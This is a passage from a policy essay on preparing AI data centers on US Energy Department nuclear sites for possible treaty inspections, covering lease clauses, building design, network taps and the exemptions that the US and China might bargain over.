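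Inspectors would also have much less time to detect a violation at an AI site than at a centrifuge plant. If a centrifuge plant produces highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the IAEA aims to detect it within a month, according to Durst and colleagues. A hall with 100,000 H100 chips could do enough computing to pass the ban threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in under three hours. Even an inspector with the right to enter at two hours' notice would probably arrive after most of the computing was done.

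Uranium and plutonium also leave traces that are hard to remove. Samples contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium, and particles from Fordow showed high enrichment. A computation leaves only the records that somebody keeps, which an operator who controls them can delete or forge. Inspectors of AI computing would need equipment that records the work as it happens, because they could not count on reconstructing it later.

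The inspectors themselves may be a greater risk, because AI companies would have good reason to hire experienced AI inspectors, who would take what they had learned with them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI developer might therefore object to inspectors who would not concern the operators of a neighboring weapons plant.

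The continuous monitors in Russia's uranium plants are probably the nearest precedent for checking what chips do, because they measured a process and kept working between visits. They were simple by design and only had to measure uranium gas in a pipe. Russia still delayed the first installation for two years while officials licensed the equipment and worried about how the United States would use the data. When the monitors were in place, the two governments had still not agreed on what to do if the readings differed from the plant's records.

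## What leases, building plans and negotiators could settle in advance

Before construction starts, a company can still decide where to put a data center's gate, power cables and walls, and the Energy Department can still decide what its leases will require. The department may not have long, because developers had until January 30, 2026, at the latest to submit proposals for the four sites it first chose, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Any new condition would now have to come up in lease negotiations.

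### What is cheap before construction

Researchers have proposed some of the measures below. The others are inferences from how inspections work.

| Measure | Before construction | After construction | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI chips away from sensitive military facilities | Choose another plot | Build a new data center | Proposed by Scher and Thiergart and by Harack and colleagues |
| Keep AI chips apart from other computers | Plan separate halls | Move machines and customers | Proposed by Scher and Thiergart |
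| Separate entrance, loading dock and perimeter | Redraw the plans | Build new roads, gates and guard posts | Inference |
| Separate power supply from classified buildings | Order separate lines and meters | Shut down halls to rewire them | Inference |
| Room-by-room design records | Keep drawings and photographs | Open up walls and floors | Adapted from *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* |
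| Space for sensors and an audit room | Leave some space empty | Give up working space | Inference |
| Lease clause allowing treaty inspection | Add it to the draft | Renegotiate or change the law | Inference |

Much of the difference in cost comes from delay. Using a financial model, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a typical 100-megawatt American data center a year late would cost more than $500 million over its life. If the cost rose in proportion to size, a month's delay at the 1.8-gigawatt Paducah campus would cost about $750 million. Moving a gate early in the design need not delay the opening, but moving it after contractors have laid the roads probably would.

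The Oak Ridge terms would have partly separated a tenant's power supply from the U.S. Department of Energy's. The tenant would have had to arrange its own supply with the utility and could not have connected to the department's electrical system without written approval. If the final leases at other sites include the same rules, inspectors are less likely to encounter a power line that serves both AI chips and a classified plant.

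Design records would help inspectors look for secret rooms. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests that operators could declare what each room is for, and that inspectors could check those declarations against the building. It also suggests a minimum time between receiving chips and shipping them. Otherwise, an operator could always explain missing chips by saying it had just shipped them.

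At Oak Ridge, the department would have required a tenant to survey the plants, wildlife and soil before building, so that the tenant could restore the land when the lease ended. The department could also require drawings of the building's cables, tunnels and rooms. A rival might suspect officials of altering the drawings later, so the department could publish a cryptographic commitment to the drawings during construction while keeping their contents secret. If an agreement followed, inspectors could confirm that the drawings hadn't been changed since then, but not that they were accurate to begin with.

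The case for acting early is weakest for monitoring equipment. According to nacicankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, engineers can add taps to existing data centers. Taps on the links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's price, and optical taps inside it would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent. For a $10 billion data center, that is under $1 million for the external links and roughly $20 million to $150 million inside.

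Some decisions about cables would still be worth making early. Taps are easier to install when a data center's internal networks are physically separate, because inspectors have fewer paths to cover. Copper cables are much harder to tap than optical fiber, and nacicankaya expects equipment for tapping copper to take at least a year to reach manufacture. A builder could therefore lay out the networks so that taps can be added later, and buy any devices once governments know what they want to check.

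### What a lease could require

The U.S. Department of Energy listed clauses it might require at Oak Ridge, on subjects including kickbacks, wages, wildfires and invasive plants. None of the listed clauses provides for inspection under a treaty. The department's right of entry would have covered only the government and its agents and employees, so a foreign inspector would need permission from another source.

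Another term could complicate inspections because the tenant would have to warn the department before any entity from a "foreign country of concern" gained physical or remote access to the project's equipment. The tenant could lose the lease if a risk went unresolved. A Chinese inspector opening a rack might trigger this term, as might a Chinese sensor sending data out of the building. The department would be unlikely to punish a tenant for a visit the US government had approved, but the tenant's lawyers would want written assurance of that.

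The Pentagon's contract clause on IAEA inspections, DFARS 252.204-7010, is a useful model. A lease clause based on it could work as follows:

1. The clause takes effect only if the United States joins an AI agreement that includes inspections.
2. Officials assess what visitors could learn about secret work nearby. The Pentagon gives a company at least 30 days' notice of such an assessment.
3. The department and the tenant agree on a route and on what to cover.
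4. The tenant admits inspectors, accompanied by American officials.
5. The tenant puts the same duty into its contracts with other companies on the site.

The security assessment and the duty to bind subcontractors come from the Pentagon's clause, and the rest is inference. Binding other companies would be especially important at a data center, because the developer may not own the chips. At Paducah, for example, Brookfield could agree to inspections and then rent a hall to an AI company that had not. Officials could make the security assessment while the building was still being designed, which would avoid a 30-day wait when an inspection was due.

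A lease binds only companies on federal land, so inspecting data centers elsewhere would require a statute. Congress passed one for chemical plants, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. If an owner insists on a warrant, as the Additional Protocol law also allows, officials need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection or a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection. Willfully obstructing an authorized inspection is illegal. The act also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives governments no such right.

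The act also bars the government from making people waive constitutional rights connected with the convention as a condition of a federal contract. If Congress put the same protection into a law on AI inspections, the Energy Department might be unable to make tenants waive their right to insist on a warrant. A lease could still settle routes, escorts and notice, which would leave less to argue about when inspectors arrived.

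The Oak Ridge terms would have required tenants to obey all applicable federal laws, so a later inspection statute would probably bind them even without a special inspection clause. The clause would be most useful after the United States signs an international agreement but before Congress passes a statute to implement it, a gap that lasted years for the Additional Protocol.

### What China could exempt in return

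China could claim any exemption that the United States obtained for its own nuclear sites. Chinese officials have not said publicly how they would treat such sites, but state media have asked for equal treatment in general. Before the planned September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV said in a post that the United States must first prove that any rules are "equally effective against its own companies". *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes the post but warns against reading too much into one post. The post was about model releases and audits, but the same demand could easily extend to data centers.

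The Center for American Progress also thinks that Beijing probably worries less about its own AI companies than about an American company rushing out a model that nobody can control. If so, Chinese negotiators would care much more about a commercial data hall at Paducah than about a weapons laboratory's supercomputer. They might agree to exempt the supercomputer from inspection but refuse to exempt everything on nuclear land.

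It is hard to say how much China would exempt. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, without identifying the owners, so the estimate does not show how many belong to the armed forces or security agencies. Asia Society lists the People's Liberation Army among the many Chinese bodies with a stake in AI governance, so it would probably have a say in any exemption.

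At 2 kilowatts per chip, the data centers planned at Paducah and Savannah River could together run 1.4 million chips, more than Epoch attributes to all of China. China's total will grow before they open, but an exemption for even two American sites could still seem enormous to the Chinese government.

### Three possible bargains

A bargain with no exemptions would be close to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Each country would learn where the other's declared clusters were, how many chips they held and what they were used for, but would have to trust that there were no undeclared clusters. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. They also expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous AI work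 comes to need less computing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for an agreement with no exemptions. It requires members to declare all their chemical weapons production facilities and open them to inspection, and Scher and colleagues count 97 declared so far. But those governments had agreed to give up chemical weapons, so they had less reason to protect the plants from inspection. The United States intends to keep its nuclear weapons, so El Capitan alone would probably rule out an agreement with no exemptions.

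Under a second bargain, each country could exempt a fixed number of chips if it declared their number and location. Its rival would then know the maximum amount of computing that could be happening in secret, but would have to trust the country about what the exempt chips were doing and, unless inspectors could check, how many there were. Inspectors might count the chips on arrival and then leave, or check from outside that the exempt hall's power supply could not run more than the agreed number. The power check would work only if the hall had its own supply, which is much easier to arrange before construction.

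The two governments would have to decide whether each could exempt the same percentage of its chips or the same number. At 5 percent, China could exempt 56,000 of the 1.12 million chips Epoch attributes to it. A country with a hypothetical 10 million chips could exempt 500,000, equal to almost half of China's entire stock. China would probably ask for equal numbers, because the harm a secret cluster could do depends on its size, not on its share of a country's chips.

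Neither version would be of much use if the countries could not count each other's chips accurately. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, far more than a limit of 56,000. They add that if every new chip were tracked from the factory to a monitored building, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only at the start of an agreement. Governments that began tracking chips now would have fewer unknown ones to look for later.

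The third bargain would exempt everything on certain sites. A rival would know where the sites were and could watch them from space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of data centers in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with what companies had announced, and found discrepancies. Satellite images could therefore show whether a new hall at Savannah River was being built on schedule. The rival would have to trust the US account of how many chips were inside and what they did.

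A site exemption also doesn't limit how much computing it covers, because the host can keep adding data halls inside the fence. China could choose its own exempt sites after seeing the terms and put its largest data centers there. This would be the easiest of the three bargains to write, but it would leave each side knowing the least about the other. The fixed number looks more realistic than a complete ban on exemptions, since it would protect the weapons laboratories without also hiding the commercial campuses.

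### Reasons not to prepare

Security officials could object that a building designed for inspectors is also easier to spy on. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that verification is hardest when inspectors must enter places where permitted and forbidden work coexist. Its example is a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, in a plant that may be full of unrelated commercial secrets. A hall of AI chips presents much the same problem. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* adds that attackers can practice secretly on replicas of the monitoring equipment, so installing it years before an agreement would give them more time to practice.

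This is a good reason not to install sensors or share drawings early, but it does little to justify putting commercial and classified work in the same building. According to a Lawfare article, vulnerabilities are easier to exploit when tenants share infrastructure. A separate hall with its own gate would therefore be safer even if inspections never took place.

An AI company worried about its model weights might prefer private land in Texas to a federal lease that mentions Chinese inspectors, and lenders might charge more for the uncertainty. But tenants of the federal government already face political risk. Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk* reports that the Interior Department has paid wind developers billions of dollars to give up their federal leases. If the courts allow this, a future government could do the same to a data center. Some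 companies might therefore welcome a clause that set limits on inspections in advance, especially if it promised compensation for lost working time.

Negotiators might also dislike making a concession before talks begin. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." An official who agrees may see little reason to make American data centers easier to inspect. A clause that took effect only under a treaty would give China no rights beforehand. Still, if only the United States prepared for inspection, Chinese negotiators might take access to American sites for granted and bargain only over access to their own.

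Finally, nobody may ever need these preparations. Asia Society expects the US-China dialogue to take at least a year or two and to produce a mixture of technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures, not a single arms control treaty. Amodo, which builds verification equipment, argues for developing the tools anyway so that governments have the option. Whether an option is worth buying depends on its price. Leaving other benefits aside, a measure makes financial sense now if:

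*cost now < chance of needing it × cost of adding it later*

Suppose, using invented prices, that a separate entrance would cost $5 million if included in the original plans but $100 million if added to a working data center. Building it at the start would be worthwhile if the chance of inspections were above 5 percent. If network taps cost almost the same now as later, buying them early would make sense only if inspections were nearly certain. The entrance could also be useful without an inspection agreement, because the tenant's uncleared staff and delivery drivers would no longer have to pass through a guarded nuclear site.
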